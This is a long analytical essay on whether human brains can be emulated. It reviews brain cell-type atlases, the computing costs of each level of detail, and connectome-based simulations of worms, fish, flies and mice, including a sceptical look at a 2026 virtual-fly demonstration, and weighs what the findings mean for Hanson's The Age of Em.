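| Excitatory neurons of the cortex, hippocampus and olfactory areas | 517 |
| Inhibitory neurons of the cortex, striatum and nearby regions | 1,051 |
| Hypothalamus and extended amygdala | 1,404 |
| Excitatory neurons of the thalamus and habenula | 148 |
| Midbrain and hindbrain: excitatory, serotonin and dopamine neurons | 1,431 |
| Midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum: inhibitory neurons | 1,040 |

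The second and third rows share several hundred clusters, so the rows add up to more than the total. Even so, the last two rows contain almost half of all the clusters in the brain, and adding the hypothalamus and extended amygdala brings the share to nearly three-quarters.

These numbers seem to strengthen Hanson's argument. According to Nowinski, the human brainstem, striatum and diencephalon (mainly the thalamus and hypothalamus) together contain about 700 million neurons, less than 1 per cent of the total. If human brains resemble mouse brains in this respect, these regions include more than half of the cell types, so someone could understand the other 99 per cent of neurons and still have most of the types left to study.

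Smigrodzki had also predicted part of this pattern, since he thought the lower brain needed more genetic information than the cortex. But the cortex is more complex than "one uniform algorithm" might suggest. Earlier work combining seven datasets found 70 reliably distinct cell types in the mouse's primary motor cortex alone.

Two similar clusters might do the same job with slightly different settings, however, so they are not necessarily separate mechanisms. Yao and colleagues found that cell types in the upper part of the brain are fewer but differ greatly from one another, while those in the lower part are more numerous and more alike. When they tested how well a computer could assign cells to the right group, its median accuracy was 98 per cent for subclasses but 87 per cent for clusters.

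Different laboratories also find somewhat different clusters. The preprint *Cluster replicability in single-cell and single-nucleus atlases of the mouse brain* (French, Suresh and Gillis, 2025) compared this atlas with another that had 5,030 clusters, and found only 2,009 pairs in which each cluster was the other's closest match. Agreement was best in the cerebellum and worst in the hypothalamus. Several groups of midbrain and hindbrain neurons matched better than average, which suggests that much of the variety there is real. Roughly 2,000 types are therefore well supported, and an unknown number of the remaining clusters may be real too.

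The human data are coarser. *RNA regulation in brain function and disease 2022 (NeuroRNA)*, a conference report, describes an atlas that sorts more than 3.3 million cells, from about 100 places in three people's brains, into 31 broad "superclusters". The published version, by Siletti, Linnarsson and colleagues, divides these into 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters, and it too shows great diversity in the midbrain and hindbrain. We can't conclude that people have fewer cell types than mice, because the two teams sampled different numbers of places and drew the boundaries between cell types differently.

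The number of neuron types counted in a brain depends heavily on how types are defined. Schlegel and colleagues sorted the roughly 139,000 neurons of an adult fly's brain into 8,453 types, or about 16 neurons per type. A mouse brain has hundreds of times as many neurons, but researchers have catalogued fewer types in it. The fly researchers relied mainly on the shapes of neurons and their connections, which they could see in a complete wiring diagram, whereas the mouse researchers relied on gene activity. *A multimodal spatial atlas of transcriptomic, morphological, and electrophysiological cell type densities* (Verasztó, Roussel and colleagues, 2026) presents a mouse atlas that combines gene activity, shape and electrical behaviour, which earlier atlases had not done. Someone writing cell models would care most about electrical behaviour and how it changes, and types defined that way need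 not match those defined by genes or shape.

### Whether the intricate regions matter for intelligence

Smigrodzki agreed with Hanson that the brainstem would take a long time to understand, but said the genetically complex regions are "not important for being smart". In his view, they take in information from the gut and make it move, while intelligence comes from the cortex and its interaction with parts of the basal ganglia, and these are genetically simple. He guessed that the change from chimpanzee to human intelligence might take as little as 9 kilobytes of genetic code.

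Even if that guess is right, it may not help him much. A 9-kilobyte update can transform a program, but only because the rest of the program is already there. The figure would measure the difference between a chimpanzee's brain and a person's, not how much design they share. Zador likewise sees no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamental principle that a mouse's lacks. He concludes that most of the difficulty is in getting as far as the mouse.

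The mouse atlas provides a more direct test. Most dopamine clusters are in the midbrain, all serotonin clusters are in the midbrain or hindbrain, and all noradrenaline clusters are in the hindbrain. These chemicals reach much of the forebrain, where they affect attention, motivation and learning. Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons in the midbrain and often impairs planning and memory as well as movement. An injury to the upper brainstem can put a person with an undamaged cortex into a coma. Smigrodzki counted the basal ganglia among the parts that matter for intelligence, but they depend on dopamine from the midbrain to learn. His claim is therefore too strong as a description of human brains.

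But intelligence could depend on a region without depending on its details. A computer needs a power supply, but any supply with the right voltage will work. If the cortex and basal ganglia mainly need a signal that things have gone better or worse than expected, an engineer might replace thousands of intricate circuits with a short rule.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as better. For a person, this depends on hunger, pain, curiosity and the wish for approval, and the hypothalamus and brainstem contribute to at least some of these. The designer of an AI system can choose a simpler goal. Someone who simplified an em's lower brain would have to preserve whatever made the original person get up and work, or find a substitute. Smigrodzki's reply is therefore a fairly good argument about AI, the subject of Hanson's essay, but a weaker one about editing ems.

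### Component kinds and functional circuits

An ordinary em would keep its lower brain, so Hanson's engineers would need models of all the cell types in it. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Byrnes compares *N*, the number of different components that someone must describe to copy a brain without understanding it, with *M*, the number of functional circuits that someone must describe to reverse engineer it. He suspects that the two numbers are about the same. Supporters of copying tend to assume that *N* is much smaller than *M*, because a few kinds of neuron could form a vast variety of circuits.

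The atlases support him about *N*. Even the subclasses number 338, and the well-supported clusters number in the thousands. Many of these cells are also odd in the way he predicted. Of the 39 dopamine clusters in the main midbrain group, 35 appear to release a second or third transmitter as well. About 79 per cent of all clusters use at least one gene for a neuropeptide, the class of signalling chemical that includes oxytocin. This makes it risky to assume that the oxytocin cells are a rare exception, though it doesn't prove that most neurons are as troublesome.

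But thousands of types may not require thousands of separate models. One set of equations might cover a whole subclass, with different parameter values for each cluster, and a laboratory could measure those values without discovering a new mechanism each time. If instead each of the 5,322 clusters took as long as the oxytocin cells, about twenty years, a thousand laboratories would need just over a century. That would be a huge project, but well within the thousand years Hanson allows.

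Byrnes's limit on *M* is less secure. He thinks there can be at most a few thousand functional circuits, because people have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which are also needed to build the rest of the body. But cells use genes in combination. Yao and colleagues found that combinations of transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on and off, distinguish cell types throughout the brain. Thirteen such switches, each on or off, have 2¹³ (8,192) combinations, enough to give every mouse cluster its own. Byrnes is right that there is a limit, since each circuit still needs some instructions of its own, but we can't work out where it is from the number of genes.

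Nobody has a list of functional circuits to compare with the list of cell types. The evidence makes it less likely that copying a brain needs only a few component models, but it doesn't show which of the two jobs is larger.

### Short programs and large networks

Machine learning offers the best evidence that a few mechanisms can produce a wide range of abilities. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network contains millions of connection strengths, and nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog. They conjecture that the brain's rules of development and learning are likewise far easier to understand than the results.

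Their explanation is that the world is complicated and most of what a capable system knows comes from the world. Three rules are enough to play perfect tic-tac-toe, but nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that one in a famous song is red. They presumably weren't born with this knowledge, and no one could derive it from a principle.

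In his essay on 99 per cent brains, Hanson inferred from the vast capacity of human brains that they embody a great many lines of code, and he wrote that "content matters more than architecture". Content may well matter more, but trained networks learn most of theirs without anyone designing it. A wide range of abilities is therefore weak evidence for many separate mechanisms.

Kording and Lillicrap's 100 lines call on libraries of existing code, much as genes rely on the chemistry of the cell. Leaving out that code matters little, because a programmer could write a bare version of what the network needs in a few thousand lines. A more important omission is the good deal of useful structure that animals are born with, since an artificial network usually starts with random connections.

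Zador's examples of innate behavior include colts that walk within hours of birth and spiders that hatch ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig different kinds of burrow, and young mice raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. He suggests that training an artificial network corresponds to both evolution and individual learning. If so, some of what the network stores in its millions of connections corresponds to what an animal inherits, and comparing only the training program with the genome understates the inherited part.

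Proof that one learning rule is enough wouldn't show that the brain evolved only one. Natural selection keeps what works, so a brain with two hundred specialised ways of learning could have evolved even if a simpler design was possible.

The training data also complicate the comparison. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) says that a network's architecture, objective and learning rule can be described compactly, but that the data it learns from are "undeniably non-compact". Today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which people produced using whatever mechanisms they inherited. A model can learn from novels how jealous people behave without a special mechanism for jealousy, even though the novelists may have needed one to write them.

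## Do models built from wiring and simple cell rules behave like the animal?

Even if a brain has few mechanisms, modellers must decide how much detail to include for each one. A line of arithmetic might be enough to model how a synapse strengthens, or it might take a simulation of hundreds of kinds of protein. Hanson's signal argument implies that something close to the line of arithmetic should be enough, while sceptics such as Jones expect it to fail. Researchers can now test this on small animals by building models from complete wiring diagrams and comparing them with living nervous systems.

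Sandberg and Bostrom thought the ideal test would start with a model at the highest possible resolution and simplify it step by step, noting when its behaviour began to change. Nobody has such a model of any brain, so researchers start with crude models and look at how their behaviour differs from the animal's. Sandberg and Bostrom did not assume that simplified models would behave like the animal, because experimenters could sometimes influence an animal's decision about what it had sensed by stimulating a single neuron. Very small disturbances can therefore grow into differences in behaviour.

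### What each level of detail would cost

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing that a human brain would need, running at normal speed, at most of their eleven levels of detail.

| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Functional modules, as in classic AI | no estimate | no estimate |
| 2 | Connections between brain regions | 0.00003 | no estimate |
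| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | Spikes and the state of each synapse | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages within cells | 10,000 | 10²² |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ |
| 9 | Where those complexes are in the cell | 10⁹ | 10³⁰ |
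| 10 | Individual molecules | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | no estimate | no estimate |

The last column is the product of the number of items in the model, the operations needed to update each one, and the updates per second. At level 5, for example, 10¹⁵ small compartments of cells, with 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 updates a second, give 10²². The entry for level 4 looks like a mistake, because 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations per update and 1,000 updates a second give 10¹⁹.

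The experts at the Oxford workshop mostly expected emulation to require a model somewhere between levels 4 and 6, a range across which the computing power needed rises at least a millionfold. John Fiala, who devised the list of levels, thought level 4 was the least detailed level that could capture what is specific to one person's brain. He suspected level 6 or a more detailed level would be necessary to include everything that ion channels and chemical messengers inside cells contribute. More detailed models need more computing power but less understanding of the brain, because the physics of molecules is better understood than the function of a brain region.

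The roadmap also estimated that a billion dollars would buy 10¹⁸ operations per second in about 2008 if prices followed the trend for supercomputers, or in about 2023 if they followed the slower trend for ordinary computers. The first machine to reach that speed on the standard test, Frontier in Tennessee, did so in 2022 and cost roughly $600 million, so the slower forecast was much closer. Frontier would still be too slow by a factor of 10²⁵ for the molecular simulation that Jones thinks necessary.

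In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reviewed developments in the seventeen years since the roadmap. Their web summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, estimates that a human-scale simulation needs about 10¹⁹ operations per second and 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes of memory, which is close to level 4 once the slip is corrected. These figures are still rough, and for a mouse brain the summary gives a processing speed 50 to 100 times higher than the full report does. Zanichelli and colleagues think that memory and how fast processors can exchange data now limit large simulations more than processing speed does.

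### Where each species stood in 2025

The lack of data is a more serious problem. Zanichelli and colleagues compared progress on five animals.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Largest recordings | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | About ten, from different worms | About half the neurons | A simulated body moves towards food |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, checking unfinished | About 80% of the brain | Single circuits, such as eye control |
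| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | Most of the brain, but mostly without separating single cells | Whole brain, with simple neurons |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | About a million neurons near the surface | Patches of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | Tiny regions in patients | Tests of computing capacity |

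Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The recordings with the widest coverage use dyes or proteins that glow when calcium enters an active cell. They usually capture one to thirty images a second, which is too slow to show individual spikes in many neurons.

Mapping neurons has advanced faster than recording their activity. The cost of tracing and checking one neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. Still, researchers can take as long as they need to map a preserved brain. Recording has to be done in living tissue, which scatters light, so microscopes can't resolve single cells more than a millimetre or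 so deep. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect that researchers will eventually have complete maps of mammalian brains but not complete recordings. Modellers would then have to infer how each neuron behaves from its structure and chemistry.

Current maps give modelers little of the data they need. An electron microscope shows where the synapses are but reveals very little about which receptors and ion channels a cell has. Researchers have very rarely mapped the wiring and recorded the activity of the same animal. They also have no agreed test of whether an emulation works, which makes it easy to mistake a striking demonstration for progress.

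### One rhythm from many different circuits

Long before anyone had mapped a whole fly brain, biologists were modelling a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. In one of its rhythms, three groups of neurons fire repeatedly in a fixed order. The wiring was well known, so biologists were mainly unsure about the strength of each synapse and the number of each kind of ion channel.

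Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated more than 20 million versions of this circuit, each with a different combination of synapse strengths and channels. Over 400,000 of them produced a rhythm like a real lobster's, and some of these had very different synapses and channels from one another.

This is encouraging for emulation, because a circuit that works with many different settings is less likely to fail when a modeller gets one slightly wrong. But a model can produce the right rhythm with the wrong settings. Two versions that match in normal conditions may react differently to heat or to a drug, and a modeller who had checked only the rhythm would not expect the difference.

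The results also show why averages can be misleading. Suppose a cell works only if the amounts of two channels multiply to 4. A cell with amounts of 1 and 4 works, and so does a cell with 4 and 1. A modeller who averages the two cells gets 2.5 and 2.5, which multiply to 6.25, so the average cell doesn't work. Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002) reported a case of this in *Failure of averaging in the construction of a conductance-based neuron model*. They collected model neurons that all fired in the same pattern, and the neuron with their average channel densities fired differently.

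Hanson's plan calls for one model of each cell type, adjusted to the state of each cell. If modellers use average values for the type to set that state, the model could fail even if every measurement was correct. To avoid this, they would have to measure the combinations of values in individual cells, or discover how living cells adjust their own channels and build the same process into the model cells.

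### Worms send signals that the wiring doesn't show

The roundworm has had a wiring diagram since 1986, so it should be the easiest animal to emulate. In 2023 Randi and colleagues tested how well the diagram predicts how signals travel. They used light to activate neurons in a worm's head one at a time and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often took different routes from those expected from the wiring.

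One reason was that neurons also release neuropeptides, which drift to cells the neurons don't touch. The researchers repeated the experiment on mutant worms that can hardly release these chemicals, and some of the responses disappeared. Neuropeptides usually act slowly, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that many of the fast links between neurons also depended on them. So Byrnes's oxytocin cells are not an isolated case, at least in worms.

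This is a clear failure of models that contain only wiring, but it doesn't necessarily show that the levels can't be separated. Biologists have identified 461 pairings of a worm neuropeptide with a receptor that detects it. By recording which cells make each peptide and which have its receptor, they can draw a second wiring diagram for these signals without tracking individual molecules.

No worm simulation that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed includes neuropeptides. The most advanced is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. It has 136 of the worm's neurons, each divided into compartments with 14 types of ion channel, and a soft body with 96 muscles that moves through simulated fluid. The model worm zigzags towards food, much as a real one does. Removing either its synapses or the direct electrical junctions between its cells impaired its forward movement.

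The modellers had electrical measurements for only five representative neurons and assigned properties to the rest by grouping neurons with similar functions. They then adjusted the connections until activity in the network resembled recordings from real worms, so the resemblance isn't evidence that the wiring alone determines the activity. The adjusted synapses may also be compensating for the missing neuropeptides, in which case the model could stop matching the worm's activity as soon as the worm did something else.

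An alternative is to ignore the biology and train an artificial neural network to predict a worm's brain activity. Simeon and colleagues did this with recordings from 284 worms. Their predictions were good for up to about 20 seconds, and extending them to about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Predicting activity without knowing its causes therefore takes a lot of data, even for a nervous system this small.

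Worms may be a poor guide to larger animals because most of their neurons don't seem to fire spikes and they rely unusually heavily on signals outside synapses. A result from zebrafish larvae is more favourable to simple models. When a fish moves its eyes, a circuit in its brainstem holds them in the new position. Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) traced about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses in this region. They represented each neuron by a single number, its level of activity, and assumed that its inputs add up in proportion to the number of synapses. Their model had no spikes or ion channels, but it used earlier findings about which neurons excite and which inhibit. It correctly predicted how sensitivity to eye position varies across each population of neurons, as measured in 20 other fish.

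### A whole fly brain with one adjustable number

Shiu and colleagues (2024) went much further with a similar approach. They modelled more than 127,000 neurons of an adult fruit fly and the 50 million synapses between them. Each neuron follows a standard rule called "leaky integrate-and-fire". In its simplest form, the voltage *V* of a neuron changes according to

*τ dV/dt = V₀ − V + I*

where *V₀* is the resting voltage, *τ* sets how quickly the neuron returns to rest, and *I* is the input from other neurons. When *V* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and *V* returns to rest. Each spike from a neuron with *n* synapses onto the target changes *I* by *w* × *n*, upwards if the first neuron excites and downwards if it inhibits.

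Every neuron had the same resting voltage, threshold and time constant, taken from earlier studies of flies. The modellers inferred whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory from the neuron's transmitter, which software predicted from microscope images. They fitted only one number, *w*, the strength of a single synapse, which was the same throughout the brain. They chose it so that when the neurons that taste sugar fired 100 times a second, MN9, a motor neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube, fired at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

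They then activated other taste neurons, and the neurons that detect movement of the antennae, and compared the model's responses with recordings from real flies. They also checked whether silencing a neuron stopped a behaviour and whether switching it on caused one. The model was right in 91 per cent of 164 cases. It correctly made a new prediction that a little-studied group of taste neurons inhibits feeding. Another team used the model to identify circuits that make a walking fly stop.

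This is the best evidence so far that a modeller can leave out most of the detail in a neuron. The model has no ion channels, cell shapes or electrical junctions, and it omits differences in electrical behaviour between the thousands of cell types that biologists have identified among these neurons. Jones's view that a simulation must work at the scale of molecules is wrong for this kind of prediction.

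But the predictions are mostly about which neurons take part in a response, which a wiring diagram should be best at showing. The 91 per cent is also hard to interpret without a baseline. If most neurons have no effect on feeding, a model that always predicted "no effect" would score well too. The simulated brain is silent until someone activates part of it, whereas a living brain is always active. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, note that nobody has yet simulated a fly's brain with all its neurons active at their normal resting levels.

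The model also treats dopamine and serotonin as if they only excited other neurons, so it has nothing like hunger. Real flies often choose cooler places when they are hungry and warmer ones when they have eaten. A model in which the same input always has the same effect can't reproduce this.

Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) fitted far more parameters in their model of the fly's visual system. They built a network of about 45,000 non-spiking neurons, taking the connections and their signs from biological data. They didn't know the resting voltage or time constant of each cell type, or the strength of a synapse between one type and another, so they fitted these values by training the network to estimate the direction and speed of everything that moved in clips from an animated film.

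After training, the model neurons had many of the properties that biologists had measured in real ones. Some responded to light turning on and others to light turning off, and the cells known to detect motion in particular directions did so in the model. The researchers had not trained individual neurons to respond in these ways. When they changed the wiring or the signs of the connections, the results got much worse, so the results depended on the connectome.

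This success poses a problem for Hanson's view. The researchers could fill in the missing values only because they already knew that this part of the brain detects motion, which is the kind of functional knowledge Byrnes says modellers will need. They would have no task to train the model on if nobody knew what the circuit was for.

Cowley and colleagues (2024) instead left out the wiring and trained an artificial neural network on behaviour. They filmed 459 pairs of courting flies. In each experiment they silenced one of 23 types of neuron that carry visual information to the male's central brain, and they switched off the corresponding unit in the network while training it on those flies. They used no brain recordings in training, but when they later recorded from five of the types, the activity of the network's units correlated with that of the real neurons at about 0.35. Training on behaviour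 can therefore recover some of what happens inside a brain, especially if experimenters also interfere with the brain. So far it recovers only a modest amount, which is a reason to doubt that recordings of a person's behaviour would be enough to copy them.

### A cubic millimetre of mouse

The MICrONS consortium, which published its main results in 2025, has the largest dataset on wiring and activity from one mammal. Its researchers showed films to a mouse on a treadmill and recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in its visual cortex during 14 sessions over six days. Then they sliced and imaged a cubic millimetre of the same tissue, which contained about 120,000 neurons, and used software to find 523 million synapses. By January 2025, people had checked the axons of only about 1,700 neurons, so most of the map was still unreliable in detail.

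Ding and colleagues (2025) used these data to show that neurons that respond to similar things are more likely to connect, even after accounting for the greater chance of connection between neurons whose fibres run close together. A mouse's wiring therefore contains information about what its neurons do, which is encouraging for emulation. But finding this statistical tendency falls far short of predicting each neuron's activity from its connections.

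The best predictions of activity in this tissue came from a model that doesn't use the wiring. Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the shared core of an artificial network on 900 minutes of recordings from about 67,000 neurons in eight mice, along with the animals' running speed and pupil position and size. They then fitted only the network's outer parts to each new mouse. The network predicted how individual neurons would respond to films it had not been trained on. It is an excellent simulation of part of the visual cortex, but not an emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense.

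Models built from parts have had more trouble. The Allen Institute modelled a column of mouse visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons and 179,000 simpler ones around them. The modellers adjusted the connections until firing rates matched recordings, and later experiments confirmed some of the model's predictions. But a subsequent study found that the model did not reproduce the pattern of electric currents across the layers of the cortex. The researchers improved the model by changing connection strengths and adding feedback from other visual areas.

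The Blue Brain Project's model of rat cortex was much larger, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. Its designers had no complete wiring diagram, so they placed synapses where the branches of simulated neurons came close together, then removed most of them to match the density in real tissue. Critics objected that the result matches the statistics of real brains but doesn't copy any particular one. Neither model shows whether an accurate connectome with simple cell rules would be enough for a mammal, because nobody has had an accurate mammalian connectome to use in a model.

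### How much a few recordings add

A wiring diagram leaves many properties of neurons unknown, and nobody will be able to record from every neuron in a mammal. Modellers therefore need to know how much they can learn by recording from only a few. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied this question mathematically and with artificial networks in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*.

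Researchers made a "teacher" network to stand for a real brain, and a "student" network with the same connections but whose neurons started with different properties. They then adjusted the student's neurons until it reproduced the teacher's behaviour. The student's internal activity often still differed considerably from the teacher's, so the connectome and the behaviour together did not determine that activity. But when they also trained the student to match the activity of a small number of the teacher's neurons, it began to predict the activity of the rest. The number of neurons they needed to record depended on the number of independent patterns in the network's activity, which can be far smaller than the total number of neurons.

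If brains work in the same way, this is very good news for emulation, because the activity of a large network could be predicted fairly well from a few of its neurons, provided the wiring is known. But the artificial case was easier than the real one. The researchers knew every connection exactly and used the right kind of equation for each neuron. A worm model that left out neuropeptides would have the wrong equations, and fitting its remaining parameters to a few recordings might hide the mistake without correcting it. Recordings made while an animal does one thing also show only the activity patterns it uses for that.

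Experimenters can learn more by interfering with neurons than by watching them. Pospisil and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring how strongly each neuron in the fly directly affects the others. There are almost 20 billion ordered pairs of neurons, far too many to test, but the connectome shows that only about 0.01 per cent of them share a synapse. Testing only those pairs would take roughly two million measurements. Skipping the rest assumes that neurons without a synapse between them have little direct effect on each other, which is not true in the worm.

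To emulate a human, researchers would have to record from the volunteer's brain before the scan destroys it, and surgeons can place electrodes in only a few small areas. Recordings from other people could help determine the properties of each cell type, but not whatever is unusual about the volunteer's own cells.

### The virtual flies of 2026

In March 2026 a start-up called Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walked, groomed itself and drank from a bowl. According to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, Eon's co-founder called this the first whole-brain emulation to control a body and produce several behaviours. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* pointed out that the brain was based on Shiu's 2024 model, and that Eon had not yet released the new part, the link between brain and body. Shiu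 is a senior scientist at Eon and owns a share of the company.

Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) outlines how that link works. Every 15 milliseconds, a program turns events in the virtual world, such as dust on the antennae, into input to particular sensory neurons. For vision, the program uses Lappalainen and colleagues' trained model to work out which neurons an image would excite. For output, it reads a handful of neurons. Two control turning, one controls forward speed, and MN9 extends the feeding tube.

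The connectome could influence when Eon's simulated fly turned or sped up, but an added controller coordinated its six legs. The original scan covered only the fly's brain, and the circuits that move its legs are in the nerve cord. According to Eon's Michael Andregg, whose account is relayed in Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario*, the company couldn't trace the real motor neurons, so it connected signals from the brain to movement patterns in the body model. His account is more modest than Digitaltoo's report that nobody had programmed any behaviour by hand.

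Feeding depends more on the connectome, because the signal travels from taste neurons to MN9 through the fly's own wiring. But Shiu and colleagues used this same response to set the strength of the model's synapses, so it is the least surprising one for the model to reproduce. Press reports added to the confusion by quoting accuracy figures for the virtual fly's behaviour, 91 per cent in Cuarto Poder and 95 per cent in Futurism. The 91 per cent figure comes from the 2024 experiments on real flies and doesn't measure how closely the virtual fly resembles a real one.

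The model contains about 91 per cent of the fly's neurons, which is enough to count as a whole brain by the 90 per cent threshold in Zanichelli and colleagues' full report but not by the 95 per cent threshold in their web summary.

A newer connectome of a male fly includes the nerve cord, so a modeller can now follow signals much closer to the muscles. Its release inspired many online videos in which fly brains seemed to play computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at those whose code he could find. Most didn't show a full loop from the senses to movement. The Beat Saber video's creator said that the simulated fly had been trained too closely on one piece of music and couldn't play others, and it made little use of what it saw. In other projects, programmers trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome or retrained the connections. Mineault considers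 a complete loop through an unaltered connectome an unsolved research problem.

*The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) shows how misleading such videos can be. Tuthill and his colleagues connected a roundworm's connectome to a fly's body. They sent it signals from the fly's senses and trained an artificial network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The result walked very realistically, although a worm's brain contains no instructions for using legs. The artificial network had learned to produce walking from whatever activity it received.

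Modellers can guard against this by replacing the connectome with a scrambled version and training everything else again. If the simulated fly walks just as well, the wiring wasn't responsible. Lappalainen and colleagues' model passed a similar test, performing worse after they altered the connections. Until Eon's fly passes one, the video is evidence that a brain model can steer a body, but not that the company has copied a fly's behaviour.

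Eon also said it would emulate a mouse brain within two years, which seems very unlikely. One project plans to map up to 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, 2 or 3 per cent of the whole, in five years with two of the fastest electron microscopes. At that rate, imaging the entire brain in five years would take 40 to 50 microscopes. Faster methods that use light may change this, but none has yet mapped a whole mouse brain in enough detail to trace every connection.

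### Memories in a preserved brain

All flies share the feeding reflex, but a copy of a person would need that person's unique memories. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) asked 312 neuroscientists whether a preserved brain still contains such memories. About 70 per cent agreed that long-term memories depend mainly on the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses. The neuroscientists did not agree on which physical features, or what scale of detail, are critical.

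The median respondent gave about a 40 per cent chance that a long-term memory could in principle be extracted from a static map of a brain's structure, and about the same chance that a working emulation could be made from a preserved brain. The median estimates for the first emulation were about 2045 for a roundworm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human.

These answers count equally against the claim that neuroscience has ruled emulation out and the claim that emulation is only an engineering problem. But they are opinions about something nobody has tried. A direct test would be to teach two groups of animals different things, preserve and scan their brains, and ask researchers who don't know what each animal learned to work it out from the scans. Success would show that the structure holds at least some memories, but not that a model built from the scan could use them.

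### Why learning over days is harder

Modellers could ignore ion channels, cell shapes and exact synapse strengths for a fly's feeding and grooming responses. Models of motion detection in the fly and eye control in the fish worked even without spikes. But modellers could not ignore neuropeptides in the worm or the combinations of ion channels in the lobster's stomach circuit. So far, no result has required modelling individual molecules, which favours Hanson over Jones.

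But most of the successes involve quick responses that hardly differ between members of a species. Selection should have made these inherited circuits robust to small random variations in development, so they are the ones a crude model is most likely to get right. A memory that distinguishes one person from another may depend on the same differences in synaptic strength that Shiu's model replaces with a single number.

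None of the models of flies, worms or fish described here learns from experience. Their connections stay fixed once the modellers have set them, and Andregg acknowledges that Eon's fly can't form long-term memories for this reason. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* does not include learning among its criteria for a "minimal brain emulation" either. A human emulation with fixed connections could perhaps answer a question but would not remember it afterwards.

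Learning over days also involves slower processes than a reflex does. Zebrafish larvae gradually stop reacting to a repeated harmless noise, and the lasting form of this learning requires their cells to make new proteins. A model of a one-second response can treat the supply of proteins as constant, but a model that learns over a week must either include the proteins or use a simpler rule with the same effect. To find that rule, researchers would have to study how real synapses change.

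Small errors also matter more in a brain that learns, because it changes itself. If a model neuron fires slightly too often, its synapses may strengthen when they shouldn't, making it fire even more often. A synapse that grew by an unwanted 1 per cent a day would be about 38 times as strong as it should be after a year. Living brains have ways of returning their activity to normal, and a model would need to include them.

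Researchers have little data to check such a model against. The longest recordings in any species last less than a hundredth of the animal's life, and long recordings usually cover few neurons. Scanning destroys the brain, so researchers can't scan the same brain before and after it learns something and have to compare trained animals with untrained ones.

The roundworm is probably the best animal to start with. Its nervous system is tiny, it lives for only two weeks, and it can learn to approach a smell it has encountered with food. Experimenters could build a model from worms that had never encountered the smell, give the model and a new group of worms the same experience, and compare what they do the next day. To keep the test fair, the modellers would have to not adjust the model in between.

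## What each answer does to The Age of Em

Even an em that couldn't learn might find some work in Hanson's economy. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects short-lived copies called spurs to do most of the work. A firm copies a trained em at the start of a workday and ends or retires the copy before the day is over, so the copy needn't remember anything afterwards. But many of these tasks take about an hour as the em experiences it, which is probably too long for a mind with fixed connections. Like Henry Molaison, it could repeat a few digits but would soon forget how the task had begun. Someone would also have to learn each new job before a firm could copy the skill.

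Most of the book is about ems that do learn. They train, marry, work for decades and eventually become too inflexible to compete. That world can only come about if engineers can copy a human brain but mostly can't redesign it.

### What Hanson assumes

Hanson's own summary of the book includes three assumptions that matter here:

1. Brains can be emulated, and engineers can copy ems and run them at different speeds.
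2. People still understand complex brains poorly, so nobody can usefully reorganise ems "beyond a limited set of tweaks".
3. When ems arrive, other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human-level abilities, so for a substantial period there is high demand for ems' labour.

The first assumption depends on the separation of levels, which Hanson defends with his argument about signals. The second depends on how many mechanisms the brain has and how tangled its parts are. The third is linked to the second, because if human intelligence rested on a few principles, AI researchers might well discover them before anyone could scan a whole brain.

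Hanson's scenario requires brains to be made of simple cells in a complicated arrangement. If the arrangement were simple too, firms would soon turn ems into something that his forecasts don't describe.

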